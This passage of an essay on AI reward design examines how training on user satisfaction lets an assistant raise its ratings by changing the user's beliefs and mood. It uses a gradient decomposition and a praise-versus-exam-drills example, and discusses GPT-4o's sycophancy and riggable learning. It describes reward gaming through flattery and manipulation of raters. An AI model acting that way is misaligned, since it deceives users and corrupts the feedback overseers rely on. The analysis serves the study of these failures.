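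The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) takes a more favourable view of user feedback. OneRec recommends videos, and its developers argue that real reactions are harder to exploit than a reward model's predictions of them. In live tests, training on real feedback raised watch time by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for training on a reward model. Real feedback removes one source of error, since a video can't get credit for a viewer who never watched it. But watch time is itself a proxy, so a viewer who stays up too late watching counts as a success under either method.

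### A score that depends on the person giving it

User satisfaction tracks what a designer wants more closely than an Atari score tracks anything outside the game. Users can rate help with cooking, exercise or grief, and their ratings can reflect harms that nobody listed in advance. But an assistant can affect its own ratings by changing what its user believes, expects and enjoys, whereas an Atari agent can't change how the console awards points.

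Write S for reported satisfaction, x for how well the assistant serves the user, and u for the user's beliefs, mood and expectations. When training changes the reward settings η, satisfaction changes by

dS/dη = (∂S/∂x)(dx/dη) + (∂S/∂u)(du/dη)

The first term is better service, and the second is the effect of changing the user. Suppose extra Spanish drills would raise an exam result by four points and satisfaction by 0.2, while extra praise would raise satisfaction by 0.5 and leave the exam result unchanged. An upper level that follows satisfaction will shift the reward towards praise, even though the assistant was there to improve the exam result.

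The designer can't simply delete the second term, because a good teacher also changes the student, for example by making hard work enjoyable. The designer can't distinguish this from flattery using the rating alone. Armstrong and colleagues would call this learning process riggable, and their repair would require knowing what the user would have said without the assistant's influence. There may be no good way to find that out for someone who has used an assistant every day for a year.

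An assistant can become sycophantic without planning to manipulate anyone. GPT-4o became sycophantic because training made highly rated answers more likely, and flattering answers got high ratings. This supports Byrnes's point that feedback inside a reward becomes a target. It doesn't test the claim that a more capable agent would resist correction, since GPT-4o did nothing to stop OpenAI from restoring the old version.

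Asking users for ratings later would help when the appeal of flattery wears off. A learner could rate the assistant after the exam, and someone who took job advice could rate it a year later. But late ratings are scarce, and it is hard to tell which of many conversations led to a given rating. A long wait also gives the assistant more time to change the rater. OpenAI's expert testers were partly protected from this influence because they compared the model with the Model Spec, a written standard that stays the same however pleasant the conversation is.
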